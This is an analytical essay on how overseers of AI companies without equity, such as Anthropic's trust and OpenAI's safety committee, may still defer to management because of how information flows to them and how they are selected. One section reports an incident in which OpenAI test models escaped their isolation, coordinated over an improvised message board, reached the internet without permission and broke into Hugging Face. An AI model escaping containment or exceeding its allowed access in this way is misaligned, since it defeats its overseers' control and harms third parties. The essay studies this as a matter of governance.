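# How overseers of AI companies can defer to management without holding any equity

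## Overseers without shares and what independence means

Companies that build advanced AI rely partly on people who own no part of the business to check their executives. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust ("the Trust"), whose trustees elect most of the company's directors and hold no equity. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, answers to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a committee of the Foundation's board can hold back a new model. Research groups and government institutes outside the companies test models. All of these are overseers, meaning people or bodies whose task is to check a company's management. Management means the executives who run the company, including founders who hold executive posts.

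Anthropic made the case for overseers without shares when it announced the Trust in 2023. Shareholders elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them, and the company often pays directors in shares as well. All of this pushes directors toward the shareholders' financial interest. Anthropic argued that this serves the public badly when a business does great harm to people who never dealt with it, and that AI may do such harm on an unprecedented scale. An overseer who will grow richer if a model ships has a reason to let it ship, and holding no shares removes that reason.

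Holding no equity removes one reason for an overseer to defer to management, but other reasons can remain. A trustee without shares may know only what executives have told them, like and admire those executives, share their belief that the company's success is good for the world, hope for a job or an invitation later, or have only a few hours a month for the work.

### The house inspector

Suppose an estate agent recommends an inspector to someone buying a house, and the inspector charges $500 whether or not the sale goes through. The inspector has the financial disinterest that Anthropic wants its trustees to have, which means no equity and no pay that depends on the outcome. A fee for time served is compatible with such disinterest.

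The inspector finds a damp wall in the cellar, and the agent explains that a pipe leaked there years ago and a plumber fixed it. The inspector defers if they accept this explanation instead of making their own judgment. That may be sensible, for instance if the agent has the plumber's invoice or the inspector knows little about pipes. Deference becomes capture only when it lasts and serves the agent at the expense of the buyer, to whom the inspector owes the duty. An independent inspector is able and willing to write "damp" in the report when the wall is damp, even if the agent would much prefer another word.

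Suppose the buyer learns a month later that the inspector is the agent's brother-in-law. The report may have been scrupulous, but the inspector lacked independence in appearance, which means having no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt his impartiality. Ethics codes for auditors also distinguish an auditor's actual state of mind from how matters would look to a reasonable third party. An inspector can have one kind of independence without the other, since the brother-in-law may be honest and a stranger may be lazy or overawed. Rules tend to focus on appearances because outsiders can check them, but the absence of visible ties is only modest evidence of how someone will behave.

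The house example also helps to separate opportunity, motive and conduct, which discussions of capture often confuse. If the agent keeps the cellar locked, the inspector has an opportunity to miss the damp. An inspector who hopes for further referrals has a motive to play it down. Comparing the report with the wall is the only way to learn what the inspector did. With AI companies, the public can often see the overseers' opportunities and motives but can seldom see their conduct. Opportunity and motive are weak evidence of conduct, because plenty of people with a motive to defer don't do so.

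### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic became a listed company when its initial public offering closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public, describes the Trust as independent and its members as "financially disinterested trustees" with knowledge of fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. The *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from three weeks later, keeps that description.

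The Trust has five seats and four trustees. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists them: Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, who joined in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the fifth seat in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company.

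The trustees' main power comes from a single Class T share. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that this share carries no economic rights, has no expiry date, and lets the trustees elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote, where one share owned by a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president and board chair, hold two of those three seats, according to a Reuters story on a draft of the filing, carried in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous loops, listed the Trust's directors in early October as Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with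 one seat unfilled.

The trustees also have some lesser rights. The company must warn them before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, an example loops gives. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* outlines an agreement that lets them request information and resources, within limits. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who wrote the paper, helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The trustees also advise the board and the executives.

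The prospectus denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management and strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If the trustees thought a planned release was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. On Mowshowitz's (2026) reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The Trust is a "purpose trust", whose trustees serve a stated purpose (the same one as the company's) rather than a set of named beneficiaries. Ordinary beneficiaries can take a bad trustee to court. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement gives that role to the company and to sufficiently large and long-standing groups of its stockholders. Their list does not include the general public, whose interests the Trust exists to protect.

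When Cuéllar joined the Trust, Anthropic wrote that new trustees have no financial stake in the company. Neither its 2023 announcement nor the lawyers' outline says how much trustees are paid. A fee would leave them financially disinterested, though a large one could still matter to somebody who wanted to keep it. The announcement also promises disinterest only for trustees, not for the directors they elect, who are closer to the decisions.

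### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's arrangement dates from October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the people the company affects. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI's change in return for 20 concessions. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reviewed how OpenAI was honouring them.

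Under those agreements, the Foundation alone appoints the directors of the for-profit company, and it can remove them. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, reviews how the company develops and releases models and can demand precautions, up to halting a release. When the for-profit's own directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI has not explained publicly where it thinks "safety and security" ends, so it is unclear how far these provisions reach.

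On paper, the committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, because it can stop a model, while they can only change the people who might do so. But OpenAI's overseers are much less separate from the company they oversee. As of September, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the for-profit's board, so the committee's other members were reviewing a company they also directed. The agreements require a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board within a year of the restructuring, and as of September OpenAI had not named one.

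The OpenAI Foundation owns a part of OpenAI worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain, so a Foundation director might own no shares personally and still serve a charity whose budget rises and falls with the company's value. Anthropic's trustees don't have that particular incentive, because Class T stock carries no economic rights. Directors can also have commercial ties to a company without holding equity. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both OpenAI boards after the restructuring, run companies that are prominent enough among OpenAI's customers to be profiled on its website. An informed outsider could reasonably wonder whether this makes them less independent, but the concern is about appearance, and nothing public suggests that either has gone easy on management.

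Kolter's testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a rare piece of evidence about how the committee has used its power. He said it had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that its questions had held up a model on many other occasions. He also said the committee had met no pushback, which makes the testimony harder to interpret. Independence matters most when management objects, and by Kolter's account management did not. The two delays are equally consistent with a committee that would hold its position in a real dispute and one that asks only for what executives are ready to give. Outsiders cannot tell which it is without knowing when and why the committee asked.

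Two other kinds of overseer have no role in the company's governance. Outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, test the company's models or review its safety claims, generally with access that the company grants. Government testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, do similar work.

### Disinterested and independent in American law

Delaware corporate law governs both companies. When a director's decision is challenged, Delaware courts ask whether the director was interested and whether the director was independent. A director is interested if they stood on both sides of the deal, or stood to gain from it in a way that the other shareholders did not. Independence depends on whether the director decided on the merits or under the influence of somebody to whom they were beholden. A director who gains nothing from a merger, but whose salary comes from a firm that the buyer controls,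 has no interest in the merger but is probably not independent. A 2025 amendment makes the terms overlap. For certain conflicted transactions, the statute now defines a "disinterested director" as one who also lacks a material relationship with an interested person. Anthropic's phrase "financially disinterested" covers financial interest but leaves open whether a relationship could compromise independence.

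Ordinary shareholding rarely counts as an interest under the first test, because the director gains the same amount per share as every other shareholder. Section 365(c) of Delaware's corporation law takes a similar approach to public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh shareholders' money against other people's interests. Owning shares might seem to bias a director in that balancing, but under the statute it does not by itself create a conflict of interest unless it would do so in an ordinary company. A director with $10 million in Anthropic shares could therefore vote on whether to delay a lucrative release without having a legal conflict on that ground alone. The rule that trustees hold no stake is considerably stricter than Delaware's requirements for directors.

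Section 365 also protects directors who do the balancing. Their decision stands if it is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, applied this test in July 2026 in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, a case described in Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026). MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, ran short of cash. Two funds that held $108.9 million of its debt and about a quarter of its common stock offered a rescue, on terms that could leave them with 85 per cent of the company. A special committee of three directors approved it, shareholders sued, and the court dismissed the suit.

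The shareholders alleged that directors whom one of the funds had placed on the board had influenced the committee, but they conceded that all three committee members were disinterested and independent, so the court did not have to test the members' independence. Trustees without shares raise the same worry, that people who appear independent may still be influenced. The court was also lenient about how well directors must inform themselves. A challenger must plead facts showing that directors unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three sets of interests (the shareholders' returns, the people affected and the public purpose), and these shareholders had complained only about the search for a better price. A board can therefore win such a case easily while the quality of its judgment goes largely unexamined. The decision concerned directors, so it applies to the directors whom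 the Trust elects, while the trustees themselves answer under trust law and their own agreement.

Stock exchanges have a test of their own. Under the rules of Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, a board may not call a director independent if the director has a relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. Some ties disqualify automatically, such as a job at the company within the past three years or a close relative among its executives. Share ownership is not on the list, and Nasdaq's guidance states that it does not by itself rule out independence. The New York Stock Exchange takes the same view even of a significant holding, and gives a reason: its concern is independence from management. (Members of audit committees face a tighter rule.)

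That reason runs against the argument for financial disinterest. The exchanges worry about executives who overpay themselves or squander the company's money. A director with shares loses money when that happens, and so has a reason to stand up to management. At AI companies, the worry is that shareholders and executives may both want an early release, while any harm falls on outsiders. In that case, shares give a director a reason to side with management. Taking equity away from an overseer therefore removes a motive to approve a dangerous product, but it also removes a motive to police waste. For safety decisions, that trade looks sensible.

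Because the Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq classes the company as a "controlled company", which need not have an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*, published by KSL. Nasdaq justifies the exemption by citing the ownership rights of majority shareholders. That reasoning fits the Trust awkwardly, because the Trust has a majority shareholder's power to elect the board but no money at risk.

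### Four steps from a problem to a check

A company might be a week from releasing a model when its own tests suggest the model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. An overseer can make a difference only if four things happen. First, the overseer must learn of the test results. Second, the overseer must judge them serious, which takes some technical understanding and some resistance to reassuring explanations. Third, the overseer must be willing to act, even if it means a quarrel with management and perhaps the loss of their seat. Fourth, the release must actually stop, and nobody must be able to reverse the decision or remove the overseer before it takes effect.

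Equity mainly affects an overseer's judgment and willingness to act. The effect on willingness is most obvious, since delay may cost a shareholder money. Equity can also bias judgment without any dishonesty, because people who would profit from a reassuring reading of mixed evidence tend to find it persuasive. It has only a slight, indirect effect on whether overseers learn of a problem. An owner may be less inclined to ask awkward questions, but management largely controls whether test results reach the overseer. Whether the overseer's action holds depends on legal powers. Voting shares would strengthen those powers, which is why Anthropic gave its trustees a share that carries votes but no financial return.

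## Relying on the company for information

Suppose an engineer at the company that is a week from releasing its model runs the worrying test on a Monday. A volunteer with no training gives the model instructions, and in 3 of 20 attempts the model breaks into a mock hospital network. The company's safety committee meets the following Tuesday. Several people relay the result before it reaches the committee, and it can end up sounding much less serious even if none of them lies.

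The engineer has to decide whether the result is valid. Tests like this often break, so a careful engineer might suspect the mock network and run everything again, which takes until Thursday. The team then writes an internal report, which accurately states that 3 of 20 attempts succeeded under conditions easier than those at a real hospital. A manager condenses this report and eleven others into two pages for the executives, and the line on hacking becomes "limited help to novices, fixes in progress". This is also accurate, but it omits the number of successes and the fact that one member of the team wanted to postpone the release. At the committee's meeting, the line appears on the nineteenth of forty slides. Someone asks whether the team is worried, and the executive presenting answers that the team is comfortable with the plan, which is true of most of its members.

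Each of these people left something out for a defensible reason. But the omissions tend to favor release, because the people who write the summaries usually want it to go ahead, and employees are rarely thanked for alarming their boss. If the committee approves the model, it has deferred to management without knowing there was an issue to consider.

OpenAI's formal process is similar. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards for a model, executives approve or reject them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. So the committee will usually learn of a danger together with management's response to it. The committee can investigate further, and Kolter says its requests for more data have delayed models, but it can only make such requests about something it has heard of.

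### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole gave the standard account of this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it tends to go to whoever knows the facts. In their model, a superior has the right to decide, and both the superior and a subordinate try to find out which of several projects is good. In an AI company, the overseer is the superior and management is the subordinate.

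The overseer learns the facts with probability E, and management independently learns them with probability e. The overseer picks the project they like best if they know the facts, and otherwise accepts whatever management proposes. Management therefore decides in effect when only it knows the facts, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

Suppose management is well informed, with e = 0.9. If the overseer has a 0.1 chance of learning the facts, management decides in 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of cases. If the overseer's chance is four times as high, at 0.4, management still decides in more than half of cases (0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54).

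That expression does not include equity. Equity could change which project an overseer prefers, but that preference only matters when the overseer knows enough to choose. With E = 0.1, giving the job to somebody without shares can change the choice in at most one case in ten.

All this assumes that an uninformed overseer approves. Aghion and Tirole justify the assumption by supposing that the two sides' interests overlap, so that management's favourite project is better for the overseer than doing nothing. The degree of overlap, α, is the overseer's benefit from management's favourite as a fraction of the benefit from the overseer's own best choice. The overseer's benefit from learning the facts is then proportional to 1 − αe. With e = 0.9, this is 0.73 if α is 0.3, but only 0.19 if α is 0.9. An overseer who trusts management therefore has little reason to investigate, which is sensible if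 the trust is well placed.

Delaying the release of a dangerous model for a month may be a good option. An overseer could therefore refuse everything they did not understand, which would give management a strong reason to explain itself. Whether an overseer can do this depends on what happens when they stay silent. Silence blocks a release if the overseer's consent is required, but not if the overseer only has a power to intervene. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's restructuring agreements provided for its Safety and Security Committee to have a contractual right to approve safety decisions, but OpenAI has not published the contract or confirmed that the right remains in place. Anthropic can release a model without asking its trustees for consent.

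Closer supervision also has a drawback in the model, because a subordinate who expects the superior to overrule them will put less effort into finding things out. If management loses e²/2 by making effort e and gains 1 by getting its own way, its best choice is e = 1 − E. The table compares this with the simpler case in which management's knowledge stays fixed.

| | Overseer decides | Management decides in effect | Nobody knows the facts |
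|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.1, e = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| E = 0.4, e fixed at 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| E = 0.4, e falls to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

In the last row, management has lost more than half its real authority, but the chance that nobody knows the facts is now nearly one in four. At an AI company, this would mean that executives stop commissioning tests because they expect overseers to use bad results against them. In practice, testing would probably fall less, since companies also test models for commercial and legal reasons.

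In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior finds things out through their own effort, but a trustee or committee member at an AI company gets most of their information from management. Management therefore influences E as well as e, so the model overstates how independent AI overseers are.

### Too much information

A company can keep E low by supplying too much information as well as by withholding it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the University of Texas law professor Wendy Wagner, describes how this happens when American agencies write regulations. An agency has to consider the comments it receives, and courts may strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important one, so companies have good reason to send in everything they can think of. The agency's staff spend their time working through technical submissions, and groups that cannot afford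 to read the file drop out. Wagner called this information capture, meaning that one side gains control of a decision by making it too expensive for others to follow.

An overseer who receives the engineer's report as an appendix to 600 pages of other test results is no more likely to act on it than one who never received it. They are also worse off afterwards, because management can truthfully say it disclosed everything, whereas an overseer who never received the report could at least complain about that. Management can flood overseers with documents without bad intent, for example when a nervous legal department wants to leave nothing out.

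This complicates the demand that companies tell their overseers more. The committee needed somebody to cut the twelve reports to two pages, but the manager who did so, and who chose what to leave out, worked for the people the committee was supposed to check.

### What OpenAI's board learned before November 2023

OpenAI's old board is the best-documented case of AI overseers who say that management withheld information from them. The board controlled the company through the nonprofit, and its independent directors held no equity. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). He returned within days. The outside directors complained of not knowing what was going on even though Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman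 and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever held three of the six board seats.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher who joined OpenAI's board in 2021, said in a podcast interview that Sam Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Her most famous example is that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. On its own, this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI released ChatGPT quietly as a research preview and hardly anybody there expected it to become one of the most popular products in the world. A chief executive might honestly have thought the launch too minor to mention.

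The episodes in Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, are harder to explain that way. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint safety board that had to approve new uses of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model. According to Hagey, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to the model. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India before the joint board had approved the test. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned this during a six-hour board meeting. The outside directors found out afterward, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

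The remaining episode concerns OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in young AI companies and was legally owned by Altman. Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned it, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. According to Hagey, a director found out by overhearing a conversation at a dinner party. OpenAI said Altman had set the fund up in his own name as a quick, temporary arrangement and earned nothing from it. He gave up control of it in 2024. Even if OpenAI's explanation is entirely right, the directors had been relying on Altman himself to tell them whether he had a financial interest in the company.

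Telling the board that a safety body had approved three features when it had approved one was a false statement, whether or not the speaker knew it. Not telling the board about ChatGPT, the India test and the fund was an omission. Toner said that Altman had an innocuous explanation for each incident, which is why the directors took so long to act. In the house example, the agent had a plumber's story for the damp wall. A buyer who hears a story like that about the cellar, then the roof, then the wiring, may reasonably accept each one and still end up with a bad house.

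Altman said soon after the interview that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor, who had become the board's chair, replied that an outside review had found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not driven the old board's decision. His reply addressed the motives for the dismissal but left open whether the directors had known about the India test. Taylor and Larry Summers, another new director, also wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming, but they were describing how he treated them after a crisis centred on candour with the board.

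The testimony against Altman has weaknesses too. Toner was on the losing side of a bitter fight and has a reputation to defend. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, testified in an October 2025 deposition in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors. He said that much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had relied on second-hand knowledge without checking all of it. When the directors stopped trusting their usual source, they turned to another executive's screenshots, which may have been accurate, but someone had chosen what to include in those too.

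I would not rest much on any single episode here, but together they make it fairly likely that this board lacked important facts.

### What Anthropic's trustees may ask for

According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's trustees have a written right to request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding expense or effort that is clearly unreasonable and clearly exceeds the benefit to the Trust. These grounds are fairly narrow, and a company could not easily use them to refuse to share an existing test report. But they are only examples, and the lawyers do not say in their outline who settles a disagreement about whether a request is unreasonable.

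A right to request information helps overseers check what they have heard, but it does much less for things they have not heard of, which are usually the ones that matter. At OpenAI, Toner knew that Altman had claimed three approvals, so she could ask for the paperwork. A trustee at Anthropic could make the same request easily and without seeing any customer's secrets. But OpenAI's outside directors had not heard of the India test until an employee mentioned it, so before then they could not have asked for the file on it.

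Trustees receive advance notice without having to ask for it, but according to Morley and colleagues the notice concerns key actions by the board that may materially affect the company's business or organisation. A worrying test result is not a board action, nor is a research manager's decision to resume a test. The directors whom the trustees elect are better placed to learn of such things, because section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets a director inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. Much of what the trustees know may therefore depend on what those directors notice and pass on.

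### What the Safety and Security Committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to isolate them during internal tests of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee exists to oversee events like this, so the incident is a good case for asking what the committee learned and when.

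The dates come mainly from three OpenAI documents: the public disclosure of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), with its later updates, and two publications of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Not For Private Gain adds some details, and Fortune (2026) gives the date of one of the company's statements about the committee.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, on the public record |
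|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | That team |
| 27 June | Responders link suspicious activity to the hacking tests and advise that stopping the tests is not required | The responders |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents' activity crashes an internal service, the security team opens an incident, and the tests resume after repairs | The security team and the leaders handling the incident, who did not grasp the significance of the message board |
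| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown party | The public |
| 19 to 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to connect its own models with the break-in | OpenAI's responders and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement and writes that it is regularly briefing the committee on new controls | The public, and the committee on dates not given |
| 24 July | A spokesperson states that the committee is overseeing the company's review | The committee |
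| 28 July | OpenAI promises to go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group | The committee, at a later date |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings; METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, publish their own | The public |

The earliest public sign that the committee knew anything is therefore the disclosure of 21 July, about eight weeks after a team first noticed something odd. The disclosure doesn't make clear when the committee's briefings began. OpenAI wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on controls it was adding as part of its investigation, but it had connected its models to the break-in only the day before. Either the briefings had begun at an earlier stage of the response, or "regularly" described only a day or two of them. OpenAI said the briefings covered the new controls and their effect on research, but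 didn't mention how the earlier warnings had been missed.

The technical report is less precise about the committee than about almost everything else. It includes a table of key events timed to the minute, but its closing lines on remediation mention the committee without a date, as the body that provides independent board-level oversight. OpenAI wrote that its teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response. Not For Private Gain concluded in September that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier isolation failures, and asked OpenAI to disclose what it had done to keep the committee informed.

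It seems more likely than not that the committee did not know in May or June. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for handling the July incident did not recognize the significance of the team's observation, and a committee of part-time directors is unlikely to have been better informed. If it did not know, the committee could not have deferred to management's judgment that the tests were safe to resume, because the question never came before it. The published evidence doesn't rule out that the committee knew and let the tests resume, in which case the failure would lie in its judgment or its willingness to act.

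In the events described so far, a warning stalled near the bottom of the company, with no sign that anyone wanted to hide it. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to the summary reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, and according to the employees they added no safeguards. An executive who has answered a concern may feel that the matter is closed, and the release deadline would also have been a motive not to pass this one on. The Times's summary does not mention whether the committee saw the emails, so the executives had a motive and an opportunity to withhold them, but there is no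 evidence that they did.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. This is a serious gap for an overseer. Responders advised against stopping the tests on 27 June, and without their reasons at the time, an overseer cannot tell whether they made an honest technical mistake or were under pressure to keep to a schedule. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate misbehaviour by a model, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. The parts of this protocol that the company describes deal with its own staff, and none sets a point at which someone must tell the committee.

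In October the dispute turned to whether staff could still speak freely. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which was examining it from outside. On 8 October the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the committee and two other bodies. They wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak, and they worried that OpenAI would use the affair to restrict outside evaluators.

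OpenAI replied that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. Korbak said a company official had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. Outsiders cannot determine whether the dismissals were justified. Even if they were fair, they may have discouraged other employees from approaching the committee, because those employees know what happened to Korbak but not what is in his personnel file. However, the evidence of such fear comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, who are not neutral witnesses.

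The committee is now better equipped to ask questions. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government, to its board and to the committee. He attends meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer, so he also fills the place for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. An expert like him can read the phrase "limited help to novices" and ask how many attempts succeeded. Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge OpenAI and other AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders cannot verify what the committee knew before 21 July, so by that standard OpenAI should get no credit for it.

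### Whether management tells more to a friendly board

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira make a respectable argument in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007) that tougher overseers would make these problems worse. In their model, a board both advises and monitors the chief executive, who knows things the board does not. Sharing that information leads to better advice, but it also shows the board when it should overrule the chief executive, who values being in control. A more independent board is more likely to use the information that way, so the chief executive shares less with it. Shareholders can therefore do better with a board that is somewhat friendly to management, because it learns more even though it monitors less.

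The argument depends on the chief executive wanting the advice. A founder deciding whether to enter a new market may well want advice from someone who has run a large company. A company with hundreds of AI researchers may not want a trustee's opinion on whether a model is too good at hacking. If management places little value on a trustee's advice, it will not be much more candid with a friendly trustee than with any other. Advice from someone like Christiano may be more useful to management, which is a reason to appoint experts whether or not they are friendly.

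OpenAI's history gives the theory mixed support. Toner says Altman was already withholding information from the board in 2022, a year before it dismissed him. If so, a long period without open conflict had not made him candid. Adams and Ferreira could answer that the board always had the power to dismiss him and that he had reason to fear it. Relations grew much worse in October 2023, after Toner co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, which roughly matches the theory's prediction of how a chief executive treats a director who has become a threat. The new directors' report that Altman was forthcoming also fits the theory, but he may have seemed forthcoming because they asked easier questions.

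Kolter's account of a committee that can stop releases and met no pushback suggests the opposite. When management needs an overseer's consent, it has a reason to share information whether or not it likes the overseer. The theory is about a chief executive who can carry on without telling the board anything, and it is much weaker when withholding information prevents a product's release.

Evidence from ordinary companies suggests that outside directors are much more effective when they can easily get information. Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), studied what happened when American rules in the early 2000s pushed many companies to add outside directors. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened at those where this was hard. A company developing secret AI models surely belongs in the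 second group, although the study measured returns to shareholders, not harm to the public. More encouragingly, *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (2010), by Enrichetta Ravina and Paola Sapienza, found that independent directors who bought their own company's shares earned nearly as much on them as its executives did, which suggests that they did not badly lack financial information. Researchers cannot run that test on overseers who own no shares.

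In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive also controls everything the board hears. But at OpenAI, the directors learned of the India test from an employee in a hallway, and they would have learned of it whether or not Altman feared them. Overseers who can hear directly from staff and outside evaluators have less need to be friendly to management, provided those people are willing to talk to them.

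## Being chosen, renewed and admitted by the company

The agent in the house example recommended the inspector. After a few years in a town, an agent knows which inspectors are strict about damp and which are lenient, and can recommend the lenient ones without asking anyone to change a report. A lenient inspector may be honest and may never feel pressure.

Estate agents have other ways to get a lenient report. An inspector who relies on them for future work may soften the findings. An agent who can discard a report and order another can also keep a strict inspector's finding of damp from the buyer. AI companies can influence their overseers in the same ways, by selecting people who are likely to agree, making renewal depend on goodwill, or keeping the power to remove or overrule an overseer.

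A company that chooses its own overseers can make them much less likely to oppose it, even if it often misjudges candidates. Suppose that 40 per cent of the qualified candidates for an oversight post would stop a certain kind of risky release, and that the company interviews them and guesses correctly 70 per cent of the time whether a candidate would do so. Of every 100 candidates, 12 would stop the release but seem agreeable (30 per cent of 40), and 42 would allow it and seem agreeable (70 per cent of 60). If the company appoints only people who seem agreeable, the share who would stop the release falls from 40 per cent to 22 per cent (12 of 54). This can happen without bad intent, because founders who look for good judgment will tend to see it in people who share theirs.

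The three kinds of influence should produce different behavior. An overseer whom the company selected for agreeing will agree from the first meeting, and will continue to when their seat is secure. Someone who wants another term will become more accommodating as the current one runs out. Someone who expects management to overrule them may object to small things but stay quiet about the decisions management would fight for. A person with several years of minutes could probably tell these patterns apart, but neither Anthropic's trustees nor OpenAI's safety committee publishes its minutes.

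### The first trustees and their successors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a search of about a year, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl, who ran the development charity Evidence Action; Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center; Zach Robinson, the interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Neil Buddy Shah. A new trust has no sitting trustees to appoint the first ones, so somebody else has to. Anthropic could have asked a court, a university or a government body to choose them instead of doing so itself.

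In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, says that the founders' part in choosing the trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. He calls the choice of five people to oversee such consequential decisions "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Both possibilities can be true. Founders who care about safety may pick trustees who also care about it, and those trustees may then find it hard to imagine that the founders are wrong.

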